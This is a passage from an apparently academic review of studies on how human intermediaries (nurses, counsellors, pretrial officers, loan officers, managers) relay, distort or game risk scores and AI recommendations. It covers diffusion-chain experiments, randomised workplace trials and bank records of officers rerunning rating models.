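People who have to retell something in their own words change it far more than a doctor who can send a draft with one click. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) found such changes in 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read six media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

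The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information through the conversations. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 of them, 13 reached the next conversation, and three reached the last, all three distorted. Participants in that chain also introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Most of the loss came early, and after the first two positions, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing whenever someone passed the message on.

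Warnings declined less than reassurances as the message was passed on. According to the researchers' fitted curves, people at the tenth position in the chain made about 24% as many negative statements about triclosan as people at the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. Speakers also shifted the message towards their own opinion, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

Listeners moved about 45% of the way from their earlier opinion to the message they heard. If each listener passed on exactly their revised opinion, the original articles would account for 45% of the first listener's opinion, 20% of the second's and 9% of the third's. Moussaïd and colleagues simulated longer chains and found that when people who were already worried passed on a balanced message, it soon came to express their worry and had no lasting effect on their opinions.

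However, nobody had asked the participants to be accurate, and mistakes had no consequences. They talked freely about a chemical that only one of them had heard of. A nurse with a single figure to report can write down "62%" and read it out, so the chains are a better guide to how the explanation that comes with a score changes than to how the score itself changes.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether showing people the original again would undo the drift. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives, and had them write messages instead of talking. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements in total. After the fifth person, the chain split in two. The sixth person in one branch read only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other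 also read the original articles.

The articles made the sixth person's message more accurate. The distortion rate was 20% for those who had read them and 61% for those who hadn't. But in the nuclear energy chains, people who had read both the articles and the relayed message still wrote more negatively than the first people in the chains, who had read only the articles. The relayed message seems to have affected what they took from the articles. A doctor who opens the ward software after hearing a nurse's worry may likewise pay most attention to whatever supports it.

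Jagiello and Hills conclude that going back to the articles did not reduce the negativity. Their data can't support that conclusion, because the comparison had only seven people in each branch and could easily have missed a moderate improvement. They also found, with a larger sample, that participants who knew more about the subject passed on messages that were less negative, mainly in the chains about food additives.

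Retelling doesn't always exaggerate danger. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could tell their neighbours that they were safe or in danger, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings because people were readier to send a safe signal. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that when a disaster was coming, false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds, as participants gained experience. The older research on organisations, in which people held back or softened bad news, fits the first round of the danger experiments better than it fits the triclosan chains. Someone who raises an alarm at work may have to justify it, a risk people don't run when they chat about a chemical.

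### A positive test reported as certain

A single intermediary can remove all the uncertainty from a result, as Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert (1998) showed in *AIDS Counselling for Low-Risk Clients*. They studied counselling about the HIV test, which resembles a source system because its output has a known error rate. One of the researchers, a heterosexual man with no risky behaviour, visited 20 public health centres in Germany as a client and asked the counsellor before each test what a positive result would mean.

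For such a man at that time, a positive result meant about a 50% chance of infection. Of 10,000 men like him, about one had the virus and would almost certainly test positive. About one of the other 9,999 would test positive by mistake. So of the two men who tested positive, only one would be infected.

In *What Counselors Tell Low-Risk Clients About HIV Test Performance* (Prinz, Feufel and colleagues, 2015), 13 of the 19 counsellors who answered the client's question about false positives told him that false positives didn't occur. Of the 18 who said what a positive result would mean, ten said that he would certainly be infected.

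Whether this counts as distortion depends on what the client would have believed otherwise. Prinz and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of German adults thought HIV tests were absolutely certain. A counsellor who agrees with such a client fails in her job of correcting him, but he is no worse informed than if he had received only the result. Only a client who came in with doubts would leave knowing less.

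Gigerenzer and colleagues sent their results to every counselling centre in Germany, with guidelines on explaining the test. Sixteen years after the first study, Prinz and colleagues repeated it at 32 randomly chosen centres. Tests had improved so much that 25 of every 26 positive results for a low-risk man were now correct, but the counselling was no better. Of the 30 counsellors who answered, 18 said a positive result was certain to be correct, and only one gave a correct figure.

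The scoring was strict, since any answer outside 94% to 98%, even 99%, counted as wrong. Calling a positive result certain had also become much less misleading, because one positive result in 26 was now false, down from one in two. But most counsellors gave the same answer in both periods, so a client could have learned almost nothing about the test's reliability from that answer. A doctor has the same problem when a nurse says "the system has flagged him" in the same tone whether the software is right half the time or nearly always.

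Many of the counsellors probably believed what they said, unlike the strategic senders in cheap-talk models, who know the truth and distort it. Ten of the 30 counsellors in the later study contradicted themselves. One of them said that the test was 98% specific, which means that 2% of uninfected people test positive, and then denied that false positives could happen. Aligning such a counsellor's interests with the client's would not help, because she would still have the false-positive rate wrong.

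Asking more questions helped less than it might have. Counsellors tended to give vague answers at first, such as that the test was quite reliable. The pilot for the first study had shown that asking them to clarify more than twice irritated them, so the client in the later study stopped after two follow-up questions on each point. Real clients may well give up sooner, and so may a doctor on the phone at night.

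Both studies relied on a single client's notes. Neither had a comparison group, and the samples of centres differed, so the lack of improvement is only a rough before-and-after finding. Still, the method recorded what counsellors said to someone they believed was a real client, which a questionnaire could not have done.

### Changing how the number looks

Gigerenzer and colleagues blame part of the problem on percentages. They recommend *natural frequencies*, or counts of people, as in the example of 10,000 men. In an experiment they cite, 48 physicians in Munich worked out the meaning of a positive test correctly more than four times as often when the information came as natural frequencies. If intermediaries distort numbers because they misunderstand them, natural frequencies would be a simple remedy.

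Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, tested a similar change with 246 people who work in pretrial courts. They read descriptions of people facing criminal charges, each with a risk assessment result, and recommended release with or without conditions. The researchers varied whether the result appeared as a probability or a frequency, and whether it described the chance of success or of failure. They also varied the level of risk and the race of the person charged. Neither the format nor the framing changed the recommendations overall.

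The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. The physicians had to combine how common a disease was with two error rates, and frequencies make that calculation much easier. Someone told that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court has nothing to calculate, and "20 out of 100" means the same thing. Natural frequencies might therefore help a nurse explain how often an alert is false without changing how she responds to a score of 62%. The court experiment also recorded only recommendations, so the format may have changed how well people understood the risk without changing what they recommended.

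Participants were more likely to attach conditions to release at high risk than at low risk when the defendant was White, but not when the defendant was Black. A judge who saw only the recommendations could therefore infer something about a White defendant's risk score but much less about a Black defendant's. An average across all the cases would hide this difference. The cases were hypothetical and no judge took part, so the experiment can't show how much of this would happen with pretrial officers at work.

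### A machine's words in a human voice

A recipient may also respond differently to the same words because a person says them. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, tested this with an *echoborg*, their term for a person who wears a hidden earpiece and repeats aloud whatever a chatbot replies. Because the speaker cannot change the chatbot's words, any difference in how people respond to the echoborg and to the same chatbot on a screen comes from the human speaker rather than the wording.

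In one experiment, 41 people believed they were having a ten-minute conversation with another participant. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who read the replies on a screen said they felt they had been talking to a machine, compared with three of the 20 who met the person speaking the replies.

In another experiment, the researchers told 58 people that the other party was either passing on a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from a chatbot. Of the 28 people who met the speaker, 22 thought the words were her own, compared with 11 of the 30 who read the replies on a screen.

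These results are about who the listener thinks is talking. They don't show that a human voice gives a machine's advice more authority, because the chatbots gave no advice and nobody had a decision to make. In the first experiment, 15 of the 20 people who met the speaker suspected that she was acting or following a script, and people felt less comfortable with her than with the screen.

The chatbots of 2015 gave strange replies, each after a gap of several seconds. With a current model, listeners would have much less reason to suspect a machine or an actor, and would probably take the words for the speaker's own even more readily. But far fewer people would recognise the machine on a screen too, so the difference between hearing the replies from a person and reading them on a screen could shrink.

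On the ward, a doctor who hears "he's high risk" may assume that the nurse examined the patient and reached this judgment herself, when she only read it off the screen. The doctor might then treat what she says as a second opinion that agrees with the software, although it came entirely from the software. The nurse may also be held responsible for a judgment she didn't make.

People seem to work harder to understand what they hear when a human says it. In a later experiment, Corti and Gillespie (2016) found that people were more likely to try to clear up misunderstandings when a person spoke the chatbot's words than when the words appeared on a screen. They were less likely to do so if they knew a machine had produced the words. This supports the idea that a phone call can be better than a written report, provided that the person on the phone can answer the doctor's questions, which a nurse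 who knows only the score can't do.

### When someone is watching

An intermediary may also depart from good advice for the sake of appearances. In an online experiment, Almog (2025) found that people disregarded AI advice because they cared how another person would see them, even though that person's opinion did not affect their pay. They performed worse as a result.

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, repeated the test in a real labour market. He hired 450 remote workers in the United States to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. A possible contract extension depended on feedback from a human resources evaluator. Workers followed the AI less often and performed measurably worse when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

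The difference between the two conditions is the AI advice that workers would take only if nobody could see them take it. Their worry about being seen may be realistic. In *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers*, Shein (2025) reports research at Duke University in which people judged colleagues who used AI tools to be less competent and less motivated.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve how recommendations are passed on by recording both the system's output and what the intermediary did with it. The record reveals unreported changes, but it also shows who simply agreed with the system. People sorting images, however, have little information of their own to add, so they nearly always do worse when they depart from good advice. A nurse who knows that a blood-pressure cuff slipped has good reason to depart from the score, and being watched might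 make her more willing to say so.

If a hospital showed supervisors how much of each AI draft a doctor had kept, doctors might also reword more sentences just to look as if they had done work, without catching any more errors. Some of the physicians in the patient-message experiment reworded drafts without catching more errors, even though their contracts were not at stake. Researchers could test this by giving doctors drafts with planted errors and telling only half of the doctors that a supervisor will see their edits.

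## Randomised trials in courts, banks and workplaces

People in laboratory experiments seldom have a bonus, a supervisor or a real defendant to think about. Trials in real workplaces add these pressures, and people or offices are still picked at random to get a score, a pay scheme or a prompt. This is the main advantage of an experiment, because the groups then differ at the start only by chance. If they later differ by more than chance can explain, the score, pay scheme or prompt caused the difference.

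### Virginia's pretrial officers

A randomised trial in Virginia covered thousands of real decisions by judges, whereas the experiment by Zottola and colleagues on pretrial recommendations included no judges. Pretrial officers in Virginia investigate people awaiting trial and recommend to a judge whether to release them. They score each defendant on the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, a checklist of eight risk factors, including pending charges, unemployment and a history of drug abuse. Each factor adds one point, except that two or more missed court dates add two, and the total places the defendant in one of five risk levels. Before the study, officers had no rule for turning a risk level into a recommendation and relied on their own judgment.

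Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance (2015), in *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines*, tested a decision grid, the Praxis, that supplied such a rule. It combines the five risk levels with eight kinds of charge, and each of its 40 cells gives a recommendation on release and, where needed, a level of supervision. Release here means going free at the first court appearance without paying anything, either on a promise to return or on a bond owed only if the person fails to appear. Thirty of the cells recommend release. For someone at average risk, the grid recommends release on a drug charge but not on a firearms charge.

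The grid's recommendations reflect a value judgement as well as a prediction. It recommends against releasing an average-risk person accused of violence, although among defendants under supervision, only 9.1% of those accused of violence missed court, were arrested again or broke their conditions, compared with 23.0% of those facing drug charges. Judges may have released only the safest of those accused of violence, which would lower that group's rate. The designers presumably also thought that a failure by someone accused of violence would be worse, so an officer who departs from the grid may accept its prediction but disagree with the value judgement behind it.

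Danner and colleagues randomly assigned Virginia's 29 pretrial agencies to four groups. One received the grid, another training in supervision techniques, a third both, and the last neither. The full programme ran for a year from July 2013. The data include officers' recommendations in 32,760 cases and judges' decisions in 26,442 of them.

| | Agencies without the grid | Agencies with the grid | Adjusted odds ratio |
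|---|---|---|---|
| Officer recommends release | 23.9% | 37.6% | 2.3 |
| Judge releases | 8.9% | 14.5% | 1.9 |

Danner and colleagues write that officers with the grid were 2.3 times more likely to recommend release, and that judges were 1.9 times more likely to grant it. Both figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference if read as ratios of shares. Officers recommended release in 37.6% of cases with the grid, which is odds of 0.60 (37.6 to 62.4), and in 23.9% without it, which is odds of 0.31, so the odds roughly doubled. Adjusting for risk level, charge and demographic differences brings the odds ratio to 2.3. The share of cases in which officers recommended release rose by a factor of only 1.6, as did the share in which judges granted it.

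The trial randomly assigned only 29 agencies, rather than individual defendants. If two or three large agencies that already favoured release ended up in the grid groups, they could account for part of the difference. The published analysis also seems to treat every case as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Officers with the grid followed it in 80% of the cases it covered. In 19.2% they opposed a release that it recommended, and in 0.8% they recommended a release that it opposed. If they recommended release as often in the covered cases as in the grid groups overall, the grid must have favoured release in about 56% of the covered cases, and the officers turned down roughly a third of those recommendations. This is hard to see from the 80% figure because more than half of the agreement comes from cases in which the grid and the officer both opposed release.

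Judges therefore received a more cautious version of the grid's advice. One likely reason is that an officer may be blamed if someone she recommended for release commits a crime, whereas nobody finds out that a person held in jail would have been harmless. The officers had also investigated these cases and may have known things the grid left out. The trial can't show whether their caution improved the advice, because judges rarely released anyone against an officer's recommendation, and nobody could observe how the people kept in jail would have behaved if released.

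No group of judges in Virginia received the grid's advice without also receiving an officer's, so the Virginia evidence doesn't show what judges do with a recommendation that reaches them directly. A2J Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* describes a Wisconsin trial that comes closer to this, since judicial officers there may use a score-based recommendation themselves.

### What chance did not assign

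Danner and colleagues also report that judges were 8.8 times more likely to release someone when the officer recommended it. This is another odds ratio, but the release rates differ by almost as large a factor. By the report's counts, judges released 29% of the people whom officers recommended for release and 4% of the rest.

However, the trial did not establish that the officers' recommendations caused this. It randomly assigned the grid to agencies, but officers chose which defendants to recommend. They favoured people who looked safe, and a judge might have released many of the same people without hearing from an officer. The analysis adjusts for risk level, charge, race, sex and age, but it can't adjust for a parent in the courtroom who offers the defendant a home. The same counts also show that judges rejected 71% of the officers' recommendations for release.

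The rise in releases from 8.9% to 14.5% comes from a randomised comparison, but the officers may not have caused all of it. In the grid groups, the researchers also trained other people in the justice system, and a judge who learned about the grid might have become more willing to release people regardless of what the officer recommended.

By a rough estimate, the officers' recommendations explain 3.5 points of the 5.6-point rise in releases. The grid raised the share of defendants recommended for release by about 14 percentage points, and the estimate assumes that each additional recommendation raised the chance of release by 26 points, the difference between the 29% and the 4% before rounding. The other two points could come from the training, from judges putting more trust in recommendations based on a grid, or from luck. When Danner and colleagues added the officer's recommendation to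 their analysis, the grid's odds ratio for judges fell from 1.9 to 1.4, still above 1. The officers' true share may be smaller than this estimate, because some of the 26 points reflects judges and officers agreeing independently.

The findings changed again when a funder passed them on. Arnold Ventures' *Laura and John Arnold Foundation Launches PSA to Improve Risk-Based Decision-Making* (2015) attributes the 8.8 figure to courts with the grid, although Danner and colleagues calculated it for all the courts. It also reports that defendants in areas with the grid were 30% less likely to miss court or be arrested again. In the original analysis, their odds of missing court were 21% lower and their odds of a new arrest were 20% lower. Danner and colleagues had described these results as "1.3 times less likely", which the funder apparently read as 30%. Even the smaller figures are uncertain,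 because they cover only people under supervision, and the grid had changed who was supervised.

### Expecting a score

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) varied whether people saw a score at all, whereas Virginia's officers already had the risk score and the trial there changed only the rule for using it. The study took place at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans to small businesses averaged less than $1,300. A loan officer visits each business and might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. The officer then takes the application to a committee with the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee can approve or reject the loan, refer it to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information.

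The bank's new credit score used only information that was already in the application file. By the data processing inequality, it could add nothing for a committee that already made perfect use of the file. The trial ran for four months in eight branches, and a random number generator assigned each application to a group as the committee began to discuss it:

- For 335 applications, the committee saw no score.
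- For 563, it saw the score from the start.
- For 523, it first had to reach a provisional decision, knowing that the score would follow immediately.

Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. Scores reduced this by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%. With scores, committees spent about 45 seconds (16%) longer on each application, and most of the increase was in cases that took a long time anyway. They seem to have worked through difficult applications that they would otherwise have referred to someone else.

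In the third group, committees decided a larger share of applications than in the group without scores. The difference was 3.9 percentage points before they saw the score and 5.2 points afterwards, so three quarters of the improvement came before the information in the score could have affected their decisions. Committees almost never changed their provisional decisions after seeing the score.

Paravisini and Schoar can't say exactly why this happened. A member who wanted to approve a friend's loan might have hesitated if everyone was about to see the score. A cautious member might have been more willing to decide because the score could justify the decision if the loan went bad.

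The three-quarters figure is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the 3.9 points runs from almost zero to nearly eight. Committees in the third group also had to state a provisional decision, which may have pushed some of them to make up their minds. A fourth group that stated a provisional decision without a score would have separated the two effects.

If expecting the score mattered, giving the recipient direct access to the system can improve the message even when the recipient doesn't use it. A nurse might examine her patient more carefully before phoning the doctor if she knew he could open the same screen. But the effect might be smaller on the ward, because she can't refer hard cases to a regional manager.

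A score can also draw people away from work that only they can do. *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (Liu, 2024) studied about 11,000 agents of a Chinese insurance agency. As well as selling policies, insurance agents collect information about customers' risks that the insurer would otherwise lack. Randomly chosen agents saw an AI estimate of how likely each customer was to buy, based on customers' responses to advertising, which every agent could already see. These agents sold 14% more, measured by premiums, but gathered less information about risk and brought in riskier customers.

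The two results are consistent if a score's effect depends on what it measures. BancaMia's score measured the risk the committee had to judge, while the insurance score measured only demand and drew attention away from risk. Similarly, software that predicts patients' deterioration could draw ward nurses' attention away from pain or confusion, which it doesn't score.

### Paid by the loan

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper varied the intermediaries' pay. They recruited loan officers from Indian banks to evaluate real past applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and collected 14,675 lending decisions. They randomly assigned each officer a pay contract in each session. The baseline contract paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted and 10 rupees for declining a loan, so approving paid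 more on average than declining if the chance of repayment was above 50%. Another contract rewarded every approval, so an officer who cared only about money would have approved everything. A third rewarded officers for approving loans that were repaid and penalised them for approving loans that defaulted.

The officers also rated each applicant's credit risk from 0 to 100, with higher ratings for safer applicants. The ratings didn't affect their pay or commit them to a decision, and the researchers reminded them that session staff never reviewed the ratings. Even so, officers paid for every approval gave ratings up to 0.3 standard deviations higher, whatever the quality of the loan. If ratings follow a bell curve, that increase would move an average application to about the 62nd percentile.

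Cheap-talk models can't easily explain why officers paid for volume inflated their ratings, because these ratings had no receiver to influence. The officers may have persuaded themselves that the loans were safer, or chosen ratings to match decisions they had already made. If they persuaded themselves, an officer could report her sincere opinion and still pass on a rating inflated by her pay. A manager who compared two branches by their ratings might then think the branch that paid for volume had safer loans, when its loans were riskier.

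Rewarding loan officers for good loans and penalising them for bad ones raised profit per loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, while paying them for volume reduced it by up to 5%. But delaying payment by three months reduced officers' screening effort by 5% to 14%. This is a problem for any employer who wants to reward accurate messages, because it can take months to find out which ones were accurate.

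This experiment used no algorithm. An officer's pay can't directly affect a score that software calculates, but she can still change the details she enters.

### A manager's name on AI feedback

A company can also pass off an AI system's message as a person's. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* with 265 new employees at an Asian financial company, who phoned people about overdue loans. Each employee received a daily email that listed mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. The researchers randomly assigned whether an AI system or a manager produced the feedback and, separately, which of the two the email named as its source. The email named the wrong source for about half the employees.

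| Average daily collections, in local currency | Email named AI | Email named a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI produced the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager produced the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

On average, employees collected 12.9% more with the AI system's feedback than with a manager's. They collected 5.4% less when the email named AI as the source than when it named a manager. The AI system pointed out about 24 mistakes per email and the managers about 11. Employees who believed their feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs.

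The employees who collected the most received AI feedback under a manager's name. They expected a person's judgment and got the system's, which is the reverse of the substitution on the ward. But a company can benefit without deceiving its staff, since employees who knew that their feedback came from AI still collected 7% more than those who knew that theirs came from a manager. The deception would work only until employees found out, and the trial lasted just a month.

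An employee's earlier collections, the true source of the feedback and a few background details explain 96% of the variation in collections, which is surprisingly high for a month of calls to randomly assigned debtors. The direction of the effects may be more reliable than their exact size.

Nobody in that trial reworded the AI system's feedback or chose what to pass on. By contrast, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Coaching Sales Agents?*, tested having managers communicate an AI coach's feedback themselves. (Two of the researchers, Luo and Fang, worked on both studies.) They randomly assigned 451 sales agents, all ranked near the top or the bottom, to an AI coach, a human coach or a manager who relayed the AI coach's feedback. Both top and bottom agents performed better with the relay than with either coach alone.

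Two further experiments suggest why. In one, the AI coach overloaded the bottom agents with feedback, while the top agents were the most averse to taking it from a machine. In the other, 100 bottom agents performed substantially better when the researchers restricted the amount of AI feedback. A manager could therefore help the bottom agents by passing on only some of the feedback, and could help the top agents even by passing on all of it, because it would come from a person.

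### From a mortality prediction to a conversation

When an algorithm predicts that a patient may die soon, the doctor has to decide what to tell the patient. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. Clinicians received mortality predictions and prompts to hold "serious illness conversations", which cover what patients understand about their illness and what matters most to them. The clinics began using this system at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare clinics that had started with those still waiting.

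*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* gives results for 20,506 patients. Among patients at high risk of death, the share of visits with a serious illness conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The rate of systemic cancer treatment, such as chemotherapy, at the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%.

The programme therefore changed care, but the patients may never have heard the prediction. *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology* explains that the researchers made no audio recordings and relied on clinicians' notes to establish that a conversation had taken place. An oncologist could have given the patient the estimate, said that time might be short, or asked about her wishes without mentioning the algorithm. Better note-taking could also explain some of the increase, but not the fall in treatment.

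Because the predictions and prompts arrived together, this trial can't separate their effects. A later trial with 4,450 patients gave every clinician the predictions and varied the prompts. According to *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2024), some clinicians also saw how often they held these conversations compared with their colleagues, and some patients answered a short questionnaire that prepared them for one. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports a marginal improvement in documented conversations when both clinicians and patients received prompts. Unlike the other remedies, the questionnaire prepares the recipient to ask for a message that the intermediary might not have offered.

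*Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* found a similar result without random assignment. It used hospital records to match patients whose physicians received a mortality alert with similar patients whose physicians didn't. Conversations about goals of care were five times more likely after an alert, close to the fourfold increase in the cancer trial. But researchers can match patients only on what the hospital recorded. If the alerts went mainly to physicians who were already keen on such conversations, some of the difference would be due to their enthusiasm rather than the alerts. Random assignment balances such differences on average, including ones nobody has thought of.

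### From checklists to language models

None of these systems was much like a current language model. A Virginia officer could add up a defendant's points by hand, see why the total was four and correct a mistaken entry. With a language model's recommendation, she might have only the model's own explanation, which may not describe how it reached its answer. There would also be much more for her to change when passing the recommendation on. Researchers can easily compare a recommendation to release someone with the grid, but if a model wrote three pages about the defendant, they would struggle to say whether an officer's one-paragraph summary had followed them.

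The bank result could be stronger with a current model. By the third month, BancaMia's committees were deciding as many applications without a score as with one, probably because they had learned to work out the score from the file. A large model's judgment would be harder to predict, so expecting to see it might keep the committees careful for longer. They might also give up and wait for the model's answer, which they had little reason to do when they could almost calculate the score themselves.

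Trials are also slow. The Virginia project began in October 2012 and its results came out in August 2015, while AI companies now replace their models within months. Findings about people's motives should last longer than findings about a particular system. Paying loan officers by volume would probably still inflate the ratings they give, and officers who fear blame for a release would probably still be more cautious than the advice they receive, whatever produced it.

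The 12.9% gain from AI feedback comes from one call-centre system, which the company limited to five calls per employee a day to match what managers could review. A current model without that limit would probably do better. Whether the 5.4% loss from naming AI as the source would grow or shrink is harder to predict. Employees are more used to AI than in 2021, but they may also have more reason to fear that it will replace them.

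## Records of lending, forecasting and case decisions

Banks, manufacturers and probation services keep records of what their systems recommended and what their staff passed on. These records cover many more decisions than a trial can, often over several years, and the staff seldom expected to be studied. But nobody assigned scores or pay schemes at random, so researchers need a sudden change in the rules or a record of how each case turned out to work out why people changed an output and whether the change helped.

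### Running the score again

A bank can try to stop its staff from altering a recommendation by letting the model decide alone. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a European bank that did this for consumer loans. A model rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected everyone who scored worse than a cut-off. The loan officer couldn't overrule a rejection or add her own opinion, but she entered the applicant's income, costs, assets and debts, and could change them and run the model again.

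She also had a reason to do so, because her bonus could reach 25% of her salary and depended on the volume and terms of her loans but not on whether customers repaid them. The bank ranked its officers against each other at least once a week, and it checked the documents behind only a random sample of loans. Its official systems kept only the last run for each application. Officers generally didn't know that a little-used risk management system archived every run, and the researchers obtained its data.

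The archive holds 442,255 runs for 242,011 applications, which 5,634 officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. One afternoon in May 2009, when applicants needed a rating of 11 or better, an officer entered a request for a loan of 4,000 euros:

| Time | Monthly income (euros) | Liabilities (euros) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | Model rejects |
| 4:14:28 | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | Model rejects |
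| 4:15:00 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | Model rejects |
| 4:16:23 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

Raising the income alone left the rating at 12, and the application passed only after the officer lowered the liabilities. The officer may have entered 19,000 because it was the true figure, or to see how small a reduction would be enough. Either way, going back to 10,000 less than a minute later is hard to explain as a correction. The bank's official systems kept only the last line of this table, so a manager with direct access to the model's output would have seen an ordinary rating of 11.

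A single application proves little, but a change in the cut-off provides much better evidence. Until the end of 2008, applicants with a rating of 14 or better could get a loan. On 1 January 2009 the bank tightened this to 11 because it was worried about the economy, and left its officers' sales targets as they were. The number of runs then changed according to the applicant's first rating:

| First rating | Average runs in 2008 | Average runs from 2009 |
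|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The pattern of extra runs changed with the cut-off, which suggests that officers were not rerunning the model only to fix typing errors. If they had been, applicants with a 12 would have needed about as many corrections in 2008 as in 2009. Extra runs also became less common for applicants with a 15, who were now four notches from passing instead of one. Over the whole period, about 16% of the applications that failed on the first run, or roughly 5,600 by the paper's counts, had passed by the last.

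A rejection might instead have led honest officers to check the details more carefully and find real mistakes. Berg and colleagues tested this with default rates. If the reruns corrected errors, customers with the same final rating should have defaulted equally often, however many runs they had. But among loans that ended exactly at the cut-off in 2008, 12.2% of those with more than two runs defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of the others. From 2009 the figures were 10.1% and 7.8%. Two notches above the cut-off, where officers had little to gain from another run, the two groups defaulted at almost the same rate.

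Across all loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of runs (1.63 more) raised the default rate by 10% to 15%. Defaults were also more common when officers took less time over each run, and when they reduced the debts or costs they entered. An officer can reduce the debts entered by leaving one out, but needs documents to add income.

Not every officer necessarily lied. If an officer re-estimates an applicant's living costs each time the model rejects him and stops as soon as he passes, her final figures will be too favourable on average, even if she believes every number she enters. The bank makes the same bad loans either way. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

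Language models make this easier because their answers can vary between runs on the same input. If a model supports a borderline application 30% of the time, an officer who asks up to five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one favourable answer, which she can then forward unchanged. The recipient could discover the repeated attempts only from a log of every run, and only if the officer made them all from the same account.

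### Disagreeing openly

At the European bank, a loan officer who thought the model was wrong about a customer had no honest way to act on that opinion. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) studied six Swiss banks where loan officers had two ways to do so. First, the officer answered seven questions about a small firm, on matters such as the quality of its management, and a formula combined the answers with the firm's accounts to produce a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The officer could then override the rating if she filed a reason. About 77% of the 10,568 ratings needed a credit officer's approval. The credit officers' pay, unlike the loan officers', did not depend on how much the bank lent.

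The researchers compared each proposed rating with the one the formula would have given if the officer had answered "average" to every question and made no override. Loan officers raised ratings by an average of 0.28 notches when someone would review them and 0.06 when nobody would. After adjusting for differences between clients and officers, the gap was about 0.2 notches, equivalent to one extra notch for every five clients. The biased sender in a cheap-talk model similarly exaggerates her message when someone else makes the decision.

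Reviewers lowered ratings by 0.12 of a notch on average, which suggests they expected some padding. Even so, the ratings they approved were on average 0.16 of a notch above the neutral figure, further above it than the ratings nobody reviewed. Reviewers reversed about one in six overrides but hardly reacted to favourable answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers did most of their padding through those answers, while newer ones relied more on overrides. A bank that counted only overrides would therefore conclude that its most experienced officers followed the formula most closely.

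Although the loan officers exaggerated, their changes also contained useful information that the formula lacked. Among the financially weakest clients at the two banks with usable default records, the average default rate was 12.5%, and a one-notch upgrade was associated with a rate about 4 percentage points lower. Upgrades were about as informative when a reviewer had to approve them, and the reviewers' corrections were unrelated to who defaulted.

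These results are less secure than those from the European bank. The default analysis includes only 161 defaults. Whether a rating needed approval also depended largely on which bank the client used, and the banks may have differed in other ways. In the one bank with many ratings that needed approval and many that didn't, the padding was smaller, and it was statistically clear only before adjusting for officers' experience. Reviewers may also do better in other kinds of lending. Brown and colleagues cite a study of mortgage lending in which risk managers did reduce credit risk, and they suggest that loan officers have more private knowledge about small firms than about mortgage applicants.

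### A successor who will see the same borrower

A loan officer who recommended a loan has a motive to stay quiet when the borrower is in trouble, and neither Swiss reviewers nor a random check of documents would necessarily catch her silence. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found that officers at a multinational bank in Argentina became more candid when they expected someone else to take over the borrower's account.

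The bank's records cover 100 officers and 1,248 firms. Each month, officers rated their firms from 1 (lowest risk) to 5, using the accounts and their own impressions. A computer program also rated each firm, using only verifiable information such as accounts, collateral and past repayments. The bank recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years.

During a loan officer's first two years with a firm, her ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same firm and worse at predicting default. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 defaulted as often as firms rated 1, after adjusting for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, the two groups' default rates differed by 28 percentage points.

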